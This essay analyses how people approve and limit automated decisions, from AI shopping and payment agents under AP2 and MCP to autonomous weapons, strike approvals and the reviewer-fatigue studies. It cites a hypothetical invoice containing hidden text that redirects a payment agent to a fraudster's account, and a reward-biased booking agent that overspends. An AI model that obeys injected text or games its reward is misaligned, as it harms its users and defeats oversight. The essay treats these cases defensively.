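According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, Google gave an example at the protocol's launch of a shopper who asks an agent to watch a jacket in a certain colour and buy it if the price falls below a threshold. Suppose the shopper's only conditions are that the jacket is green and costs less than 120 euros. The agent could buy one in the wrong size for 119 euros, from a shop that doesn't accept returns, and the purchase would still pass every check.

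The protocol tries to limit the damage. The conditions include the agent's public key, so another program that steals them can't use them without the agent's secret key. The conditions should also expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task. To stop the agent from using one approval for several purchases, the protocol forbids it from presenting a second set of open mandates unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates would be wise to keep their own record of which ones an agent has used.

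The agent writes the conditions too, after working out what the user wants. AP2 doesn't specify how it should do this. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user has to notice the mistake on the trusted surface, and a missing condition is harder to notice than a wrong one.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Under AP2, the payment companies receive the payment mandate, while the agent and the merchant hold the checkout mandate. In a dispute, the two mandates together can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but version 0.2 doesn't specify how a bank would obtain the checkout mandate.

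### Advance approval under EU and UK payment law

Approving conditions in advance may be difficult under EU law. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) concludes that, under the Council's version of the PSR, agents couldn't avoid strong customer authentication by treating their purchases as merchant-initiated transactions, such as subscription charges. His reason is that a customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment. Unless another exemption applied, the customer would have to authenticate a specific amount and payee, which they may not know when they set the conditions. The one way Berryman sees to keep using the merchant-initiated route is for the customer to give a standing mandate to the merchant itself.

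UK law allows consent in advance, but it is unclear how far that consent extends. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank could argue that the owner had authorised the agent to pay invoices.

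If the owner had approved payments only to existing suppliers at verified accounts, this payment would clearly have been outside the approval. A payment program could then have checked the account against the approval and stopped the transfer.

### Tool inputs in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to other software. MCP's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. The protocol's 2024 version already included this recommendation.

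The 2026 version also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. However, it marks both recommendations as "SHOULD" and uses "MUST" for requirements, such as the rule that servers validate all tool inputs. It explicitly leaves the design of user interaction to each application. An application that asks only "Send an email?" can therefore comply with the protocol.

Even an application that shows every input can leave out important values. The earlier email to Dana went from the user's personal account because the agent's call didn't specify an account. MCP partly solves this by letting a server request more information before completing a call. An email server could request the user's choice of account, but only if its developers thought to include that step and considered it worthwhile.

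An input may also refer to something that can change. In an example from the MCP documentation, a server creates a shopping basket and gives it the code "bsk_a1b2c3". The agent uses that code to add items, and the server stores the contents. A prompt to approve buying basket bsk_a1b2c3 may show every input without showing the user what they are buying. If the agent adds a television after the user approves, the code stays the same, so an approval tied only to the inputs remains valid.

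The solution is to show the basket's contents and include their hash in the approval, much as AP2 does with the checkout. Approval to send "contract_v4.docx" should likewise be tied to a hash of the file, so that it covers only the version the user had opened. If it were tied to the file's name, the agent could send any document with that name.

### Complete records for a loan and a strike

Lenders and armies could use the same method. A complete approval record would need the evidence behind each choice as well as the choices themselves:

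| | Loan | Strike on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Amount, interest rate, length, fees, payout date | Target, place, weapon, fuse, time window |
| Forecasts | Expected losses, the borrower's ability to repay | Expected civilian deaths and damage |
| Evidence, with source and date | Salary, debts, credit report | Target's identity and location, building's use, people inside |
| Standing rules used | Approval cut-off, rate table, target profit | Limit on expected civilian deaths |
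| When the approval ends | A term changes or the offer expires | A choice changes or the evidence becomes too old |

If software extended Ben's loan from three years to five after the officer approved it, the officer would see the higher total interest and have to approve the loan again. Moving the strike beside a school from midnight to the morning would also void the approval until someone redid the estimate of civilian harm.

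A hash can reveal a change to the record, but it stays the same if the facts change and nobody updates the record. The record for the building in Minab could have kept the same hash for years after the building became a school. For facts that can go out of date, the record should state how recent the evidence must be, and someone has to check those facts again before the attack.

### Unknown values, missing variables and long lists

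People can't approve an exact value before anyone knows it. A hotel, for instance, may not know a guest's final bill at check-in. When a payer agrees to have an exact amount blocked on a card, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to that amount. In *Dynamic linking*, an online question to the regulator (the EBA), the European Banking Federation asked what should happen when the final amount is lower or higher than the one the payer authenticated.

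One option is to delay the approval. In another of Google's examples, a traveller sets a budget, an agent coordinates flights and a hotel, and the traveller then approves both bookings at once, when the prices and times are known. This works well if the agent can prepare everything without committing to anything. It doesn't work when an early step can't be reversed, or when the user wants the agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

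Binding also depends on someone listing the right variables. The software can tie an approval to fifty values and still omit the one that causes the harm, such as the school hours at Minab. Designers can reduce this risk by adding variables that caused trouble in earlier cases, but with a new approval system they will have few such cases to learn from.

A complete list may be too long to read. In the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, someone asked whether the payer has to be made aware of every payee in a batch that might contain thousands of account numbers. Even one line can be too much for a tired reviewer, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed. If a manager signs a list of 3,000 accounts without reading it, the signature prevents anyone from changing the list later, but any wrong accounts on it will still get paid. The signature may also make it easier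 to blame the manager.

Longer lists create more interruptions too. Suppose each value has a 2% chance of changing between approval and execution, independently of the others. About 6% of approvals become void with three values (1 − 0.98³), and about 18% with ten. Each time, the person has to look again, often because of a trivial change such as a ten-cent rise in the delivery fee. A company could let the approval cover small changes in the fee, but the exact fee would then go unreviewed again.

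## Limits set in advance on choices no one will review

A binding approval can't cover values that don't exist yet, such as the seat numbers of concert tickets that aren't on sale. Other values arise too quickly for anyone to check. If a ship's radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away, flying at 600 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds to work out what it is, choose a weapon and fire.

*Preset limits* are ranges that people set in advance for choices no one will review. The system may choose any value inside the range, but must stop or ask before going outside it. A concert-goer could allow any two adjacent seats for up to 90 euros each. A captain taking a ship through a strait could let its guns fire automatically until the ship leaves the strait, but only at objects approaching from one direction faster than any airliner flies.

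An agent that finds only 95-euro seats can send a message and wait. There is no time for that with the guns, so the captain has to decide in advance how they respond to an object just outside the limits. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable, so whoever sets the limit also has to choose a safe place to stop.

### A floor under *y*

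In the earlier example, *x* and *y* share a budget of 1 but only *x* earns reward. The system therefore pushes *x* to 0.99 and beyond, and the true value (ln *x* + ln *y*) falls to −4.62 and below. If the person requires *y* to be at least 0.3, the system can raise *x* only to 0.7. The true value is then −1.56, close to the best possible −1.39.

The person achieved this without looking at the split or knowing which one was best. Other minimums would have given these results:

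| Minimum for *y* | Where the system stops | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *x* = 0.95 | −3.05 |
| 0.2 | *x* = 0.8 | −1.83 |
| 0.3 | *x* = 0.7 | −1.56 |
| 0.5 | *x* = 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | *x* = 0.2 | −1.83 |

Any minimum from 0.2 to 0.8 gives a true value of −1.83 or better, so a rough guess is good enough here. But the system always stops exactly at the limit, so anyone setting a limit for an optimiser should choose a value they would be content to get every time, which may be much stricter than the worst value they could accept once.

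A floor under *y* also does not protect a variable that nobody listed. Suppose a third attribute, *z*, shares the budget and adds ln *z* to the true value. With *y* held at 0.3, the system takes from *z* instead. When *z* has fallen to 0.01, the true value is −6.18, compared with −3.30 for an even split among the three.

### How much freedom to leave

Economists call this problem delegation. Bengt Holmström set it out in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A superior depends on a subordinate who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The superior can't pay the subordinate for choosing well and can only decide which choices to permit, and the subordinate then picks the one it likes best from those permitted.

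Suppose an agent books hotels for a company. The right price for a night depends on the town and the date, and is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 euros. Only the agent knows the right price for each trip. But travellers' ratings count towards the agent's reward, so it always books a room that costs 20 euros more than the right price.

| What the company allows | Average distance from the right price |
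|---|---|
| Any price | €20 |
| Exactly €150 | €25 |
| Anything up to €180 | €16 |

Under the cap, the agent still overspends by 20 euros on the 60% of trips where the right price is 160 euros or less. On the other 40%, it books at 180 euros, which is 10 euros from the right price on average. The average error across all trips is therefore 16 euros (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10), and no other cap gives a lower average for an agent with this bias.

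If the agent overspent by only 2 euros, the best cap would be 198 euros and would hardly matter. If it overspent by 50 euros or more, the best cap would be 150 euros, and the agent would book at that price every time, just as if the company had fixed it. So a range is better than a single value when the system's knowledge of each case is worth more than its bias costs.

Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek studied more general versions of the problem in *Optimal Delegation* (2008). They proved that a single range of permitted choices is best if the two sides' aims are close enough. Otherwise, the best set can have gaps, because banning the middle values can stop a subordinate from shifting every choice slightly in its own favour.

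Setting the limit first also removes the advantage that Romer and Rosenthal's proposer had. The manager who wanted to pay after 6 days, but could only accept or refuse, ended up paying after 2. If the manager had first set a minimum delay of 6 days, the purchasing department, which wanted to pay at once, would have chosen 6.

The theory assumes that the company knows which way the agent leans and by roughly how much. The company could estimate this by having a careful person price a sample of trips and comparing the results with the agent's. The theory also assumes that the agent can't get around the limit, which is harder to guarantee with software.

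### Caps, accounts and lists for AI agents

A spending cap should limit the total as well as each purchase. An agent that may spend up to 100 euros per purchase can make 50 purchases of 99 euros and spend 4,950 euros without breaking the rule.

A limit is safer when something other than the agent enforces it. If a user writes "spend no more than 300 euros" in a prompt, the agent has to apply the rule itself. It may misread the rule, or hidden text on a web page may override it. If the user instead gives the agent a prepaid card holding 300 euros, the bank will decline anything more. A read-only login to a company's database works the same way, as does an email account that can send only to addresses inside the company.

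An allowed-action list specifies the operations an agent may perform and the values it may use, and everything else is blocked. This is usually safer than a list of forbidden actions, because the writer of a forbidden list has to anticipate every harmful action. But an allowed list can be broader than it looks, as with the Claude Code rule that allowed every command starting with "python".

For the contract the agent sent to Dana, a useful list might let the agent send only files from a folder of final versions, only to people the user has named, only from the work account, and only during office hours. Those limits would have kept the agent from sending the draft with the notes on price, adding the two extra recipients, using the personal account, or emailing at 11:40 pm, and the user wouldn't have had to read a longer prompt.

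The agent could still send Dana another customer's final contract, since the file and the recipient would each be acceptable on their own. To prevent this, the list needs a rule that covers the two together, such as requiring both to belong to the same client.

### Time and area limits in US Directive 3000.09

Since 2012, the US military has had limits of this kind for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after a person has activated them. The Department of Defense's policy on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for enough testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints, in line with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't stay within these limits has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator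 before continuing.

Scharre (2023), a defence analyst at the think tank CNAS, points out that the 2012 version limited only time. A weapon could have met that requirement while attacking the wrong place. Scharre also notes that the earlier directive required measures to "ensure" this performance, a stricter standard than "sufficient confidence".

The directive lets the commander set the limits on time and area. The clause allows an operation of one hour over one square kilometre, but also one of a month over a whole province if that is what the commander intended. How well the clause protects civilians therefore depends on who sets the limits and who checks them. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for still allowing the Pentagon to waive some of the senior reviews required before it develops or fields such a weapon.

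A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is true of the decision to activate the weapon, by Baum and Laux's definition. If the weapon then picks its own targets within an area and time the operator set, the operator's role in each attack is only anticipatory, unless someone is also watching and can intervene.

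The directive may soon change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 limits presumably still apply. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang takes as a sign that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, is less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

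The Senate's defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a later administration to drop. Liang reports that the bill would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately, so software could still help choose the targets even though a person would have to decide whether to launch.

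### What the Red Cross and UN negotiators proposed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) has proposed limits on the types of target autonomous weapons may attack, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. These limits would bind commanders regardless of their intentions. The ICRC (2026) later warned of a trend towards loosening existing constraints on where forces may use such weapons and against what targets.

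The UN talks in Geneva have produced similar ideas. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) has worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the experts agreed that year that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of a weapon's operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, was more detailed:

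- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously.
- The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.
- People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should be able to disable or destroy itself.
- States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

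The limit on the number of attacks works like a cap on an agent's total spending. The rule about mission parameters resembles PegasusAI Studio's requirement that an agent get permission before editing its own configuration. Both rules prevent a system from widening its own limits.

By the summer of 2026, the draft no longer included a restriction that the Red Cross considers essential. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and is back in ordinary use before the weapon strikes. A tank remains a military object an hour after someone approves the attack, so limiting the type of target also reduces the risk that the approval goes out of date.

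The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they could kill soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A person's status can change within seconds, too quickly for a limit of an hour or a square kilometre to help.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting that month, their chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone. Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. The peace organisation WILPF reports that the United States had already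 refused in March to accept the term "human control".

The review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. At about 2 am on 21 November, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, Russia's objections had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling its content or whether it would be binding.

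Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough (Al-Monitor, 2026). They have a point about exact numbers, because no single time limit would suit both a ship's missile defences, which may need to run for days on the open sea, and an autonomous weapon over a town, which could be dangerous within minutes. But a treaty could require commanders to set and record a limit for each operation without specifying the number. Investigators could then compare what a weapon did with what its commander had allowed.

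### When an approval should expire

The facts behind an approval go out of date at different speeds. Suppose a man at home has a 10% chance of leaving in any hour. After seven hours, the chance that he has stayed is 48% (0.9⁷). A commander who wants to be 95% sure he is still there has to strike or check again within about half an hour. The use of a building changes more slowly. If 1% of buildings change use each year, a one-year-old record is wrong 1% of the time, and a ten-year-old record almost 10% of the time.

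An approval should expire when the shortest-lived fact behind it is no longer reliable. This time limit protects against changes that nobody noticed, such as the conversion of the building in Minab into a school. The approval should also list changes that would end it sooner.

The law of war already has something like the second part. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify how often anyone must look, or how recent the last look must be. A commander could fill that gap with a written rule, and a company could do the same for an agent:

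| | Strike on a workshop beside a school | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values a person approves | Building, weapon and fuse | Suppliers and their bank accounts |
| Limits on the rest | Impact between midnight and 4 am on one night; no expected civilian deaths | €2,000 per invoice, €10,000 in total, and never more than the purchase order |
| Oldest acceptable evidence | Photographs from the last 24 hours and a live view for the last 30 minutes | Accounts that staff confirmed by phone in the last six months |
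| Changes that end the approval early | Someone enters the school, the live view fails, or a new report questions the workshop's use | A supplier sends new bank details, two invoices have the same number, or the developer replaces the model |
| Latest end | 4 am | Friday at 6 pm |
| What happens then | The aircraft keeps its bomb and the commander decides again | Unpaid invoices wait for the manager |

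Suppose families fleeing shelling take shelter in the school at 1:30 am. The approved time has two and a half hours left, and the building, weapon and fuse are still the ones the commander approved. Under the list of changes, whoever is watching the live view has to stop the attack. Without the list, the crew could drop the bomb and stay within the approval.

The agent's rule would also stop the invoice fraud that RUSI described, because new bank details would suspend the supplier's approval until someone confirmed them by phone.

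Renewal should require a person to act. If the agent's approval renews automatically every Friday unless the manager objects, the manager has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and a busy manager may never look at it again. But a manager who has to renew an approval every hour will soon do so by reflex. Showing only what has changed since the last approval would make each renewal quicker and more likely to get real attention.

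Limits also need expiry dates. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2023 directive is valid for up to ten years. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI may be out of date within six months. He may be exaggerating, but a limit set for one generation of software can easily be wrong for the next.

### The civilian-death limits in Gaza as a test

The reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in Gaza shows how badly setting limits in advance can go wrong.

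The limit of 20 was very loose. It allowed a strike on a house with a family of ten inside, so it would have stopped few strikes on ordinary family homes. It was like requiring *y* to be at least 0.05. The army also applied the limit to an estimate that could be far too low. If strikes kill twice as many civilians as analysts estimate, a limit of 20 allows up to about 40 deaths.

A limit on each strike doesn't restrict the total, just as a cap on each purchase doesn't restrict total spending. The army also had a daily limit of 500, but dropped it after two days.

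Abraham's sources say officers treated any number of civilian deaths below the limit as acceptable, which the IDF disputes. If the sources are right, the limit also replaced judgement about each case. An officer who might have hesitated to kill 12 civilians in order to kill one low-ranking fighter could approve the strike because 12 was less than 20, without having to justify those deaths.

An army could make this less likely by requiring officers to write down, for every strike below the limit, why the target justifies the expected harm. It could also count the dead after a sample of strikes and lower the limit whenever the estimates prove too low. Both steps would take time, and pressure to attack more targets would work against them. Without them, a limit on expected deaths may speed up strikes more than it protects people.

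Still, a good argument for a written limit is that people can contest it. Journalists and lawyers could compare a limit of 20 with the limits in Israel's earlier wars and in the American campaign against Islamic State, and ask who had authorised it. They could hardly have done this with thousands of decisions that officers each made in seconds and mostly didn't explain. If critics win the argument, the army can affect every later strike by changing one order.

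This works only if the critics know about the limit. The Israeli limits were secret, and the army had used them for months before the public learned of them from journalists. Armies have a real reason for secrecy, because an armed group that knew the limit was 20 could keep 21 civilians around each of its commanders. Companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a fraudster who knows an agent pays invoices below £1,000 will ask for £999. But an army can show its limits to a court or a parliamentary committee without telling the enemy, and a company can show them to an auditor.

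Those reviewers also need to know what happened under the limit. Liang reports that the Senate bill would require AI weapons to keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The bill would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that the weapons work as expected. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

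## Choosing which variables a person should check

Complete approval records and shorter expiry times give people more to check. The main objection is that someone who has to check ten variables may check all ten badly, including the one they used to check well.

Experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) support this objection. In them, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a statistical model. Everyone with the model saw the same predictions, but some also saw its formula. The model greatly overpriced a few odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who saw the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartments'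 features.

A more recent experiment, on approving the actions of AI agents, points the other way. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In their main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices. The file's name and the recipient both look fine. Four groups saw different amounts of information:

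| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with more to read made better decisions, though they took about twice as long and found the work more demanding. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, so they don't show how people would do on their two-hundredth request.

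The two results are compatible because the formula was the same for every apartment, so it couldn't show which prediction was wrong, whereas the agent's history contained evidence that a request was unsafe. It makes sense to add information that could reveal an error and leave out information that only explains how the software works.

People can miss errors even with a well-chosen list. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, an agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six people noticed. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to a list of unreviewed variables. People found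 errors faster with it, but their final answers weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed something.

### Fewer requests and tired reviewers

Sending people fewer approval requests to reduce overload can let more unwanted actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action let 40% of those seven through. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group let 60% of the seven through.

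The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and its members personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The experiment shows that cutting requests by 40% isn't enough to make people careful. Because the groups' systems differed in several ways, it doesn't show that fewer requests make people careless.

Reviewers may also become more lenient over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. The agents improved during this period, which could justify some of the change, and the researchers did not measure code quality.

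Some users give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 80 of them involved users who had let the agent act without asking. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that if each request tires the reviewer, further requests beyond some point make the system less safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

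### How many errors people catch

Research on this question is older than AI agents. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran online experiments in which people predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants with an algorithm's advice. Participants did worse than the algorithm alone and couldn't judge its accuracy. In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly couldn't do what the policies required of them. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

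Later results vary widely, and the mammogram experiment described earlier is among the most worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

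Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and measured automation bias at 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

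The task and the reviewer's motivation probably explain part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used online workers with nothing at stake.

But even experts can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human caught between 12% and 26% of the errors made by specialised AI agents. The human's review was still useful because the human often noticed scientifically implausible results, while the agents found faults in code and logs. By contrast,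 *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

People supervising a coding agent often missed defects when nothing looked wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people code that passed the basic tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

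### A rule for spending attention

A simple estimate can show which variables are worth checking. The gain from checking a variable is the chance that it is wrong, times the harm if it is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, minus the value of the time the check takes.

Suppose an army can check a target's identity or location before a strike. An error in either does 100 units of harm, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors:

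| | Identity | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 2% | 15% |
| Harm if wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of catching the error | 80% | 80% |
| **Gain before the cost of the check** | **1.6** | **12** |

If the drawbacks of each check total 2 units, checking the identity produces a net loss of 0.4 units and checking the location produces a net gain of 10. That total should include the reviewer's time, any delay, and the harm from refusing correct decisions.

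The same sum can account for the overload objection. If the reviewer checks both variables and still catches 80% of errors, the gain before costs is 13.6. If the second check lowers the catch rate to 60% for both, the gain falls to 10.2, less than the 12 from checking the location alone. In this example, checking both is worthwhile only if the catch rate stays above about 71%, and any cost of the second check raises that threshold.

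The 80% is also a high estimate for the identity, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority voting increased the miss rate, because most voters tended to be wrong on the same images. If the reviewer catches only 40% of wrong identities, the gain from that check is 0.8.

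Checking identity would still come first if a wrong identity did 1,000 units of harm, because the check would then gain 16. The 2% error rate may also be low only because someone already checks identities. If an army removed that check because the rate was low, the rate could rise to 10%. The calculation therefore needs the error rate before any check.

A person also doesn't need to check a variable in every case. Suppose a quarter of locations are based on old information and are wrong 45% of the time, while the rest are wrong 5% of the time, so the average is still 15%. Checking a location based on old information gains 36 units on average, and checking any other gains 4. A reviewer who checks only the locations based on old information makes a quarter of the checks and sees three-quarters of the errors.

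Reviewers seem to prefer checking selected cases to checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Those who tried to check every answer found it ineffective and frustrating, and felt better about concentrating on borderline cases.

### Easy checks and useful checks

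Many approval screens show whatever is easiest to check, such as a supplier's name, but software often gets those variables right. In the cheque-reading test, for instance, checking the bank's name would have caught no errors, because the best model already had a perfect score on that field.

The ranking can still change depending on how long each check takes. If checking the identity takes one minute and checking the location takes four, the location check gains 3 units a minute and the identity check gains 1.6. If the location check takes ten minutes, it gains only 1.2 units a minute. An army with a fixed number of reviewers might then check more identities, but it would usually be better to speed up the location check, for instance by putting a current image next to the approval button.

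Reviewers who choose which variables to check may drift towards the easy ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if the correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Missing information is particularly easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

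To use the rule, an organisation needs an error rate for each variable. The best way to estimate these rates is to take a random sample of past cases and have someone establish the right values from fresh evidence. The sample has to cover every variable that matters, unlike the Lavender sample, which was checked only for affiliation. Records of past corrections are easier to get but include only the errors that someone noticed.

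Software can also estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and the EDPS recommends showing operators these confidence scores. The scores need testing too. If the software gives each of 1,000 account numbers a confidence score of 95%, about 950 of them should be right.

### Changing a value to see if it matters

A variable is worth showing to the reviewer if a different value would change the result and the reviewer would respond to the difference. An organisation can test both conditions by changing the value in a copy of a real case.

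To test how a variable affects the result, someone reruns the decision with only that variable changed, across the whole range of values the software could choose. The test should also change variables in combination, because the effect of one can depend on another. For example, moving a strike beside a school from midnight to ten in the morning may kill children on a Monday but change nothing on a Sunday.

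To test its reviewers, the organisation randomly divides them into two groups. Suppose 100 managers see a payment to the right account, and 100 see the same payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record. If 92 managers in the first group and 90 in the second approve it, few are using the account number. With groups this size, the true difference could still be as large as 10 percentage points, so a larger test would be better. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a test of this kind.

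| | Reviewers' answers change | Reviewers' answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The result gets much worse** | Keep showing the variable | Make it more prominent, or give the check to someone else |
| **The result barely changes** | Hide it, because it may cause needless refusals | Hide it |

The top right cell is the dangerous one, and the account number belongs there if managers approve wrong accounts almost as often as right ones. Displaying the number in larger type may not help if managers don't know what it should be. Showing the supplier's usual account beside it, with any difference highlighted, gives them something to compare it with.

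### Random samples

Checks before a decision can't cover everything, so organisations also need audits, in which someone examines decisions after they have taken effect. An auditor can spend an hour on a case that an approver had to decide in a minute, and can look at variables that nobody reviewed at the time.

A small random sample is enough to reveal a common problem. If 10% of cases contain an error, an auditor who checks 20 random cases has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% of cases contain an error, that chance falls to 18%, and the auditor needs to check about 300 cases for a 95% chance.

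These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who catches only a third of errors, like the physicians who reviewed messages to patients, has about a 49% chance of finding at least one in the 20 cases. Finding no errors is also weak evidence that the error rate is low, since even with a perfect auditor, 20 clean cases are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%.

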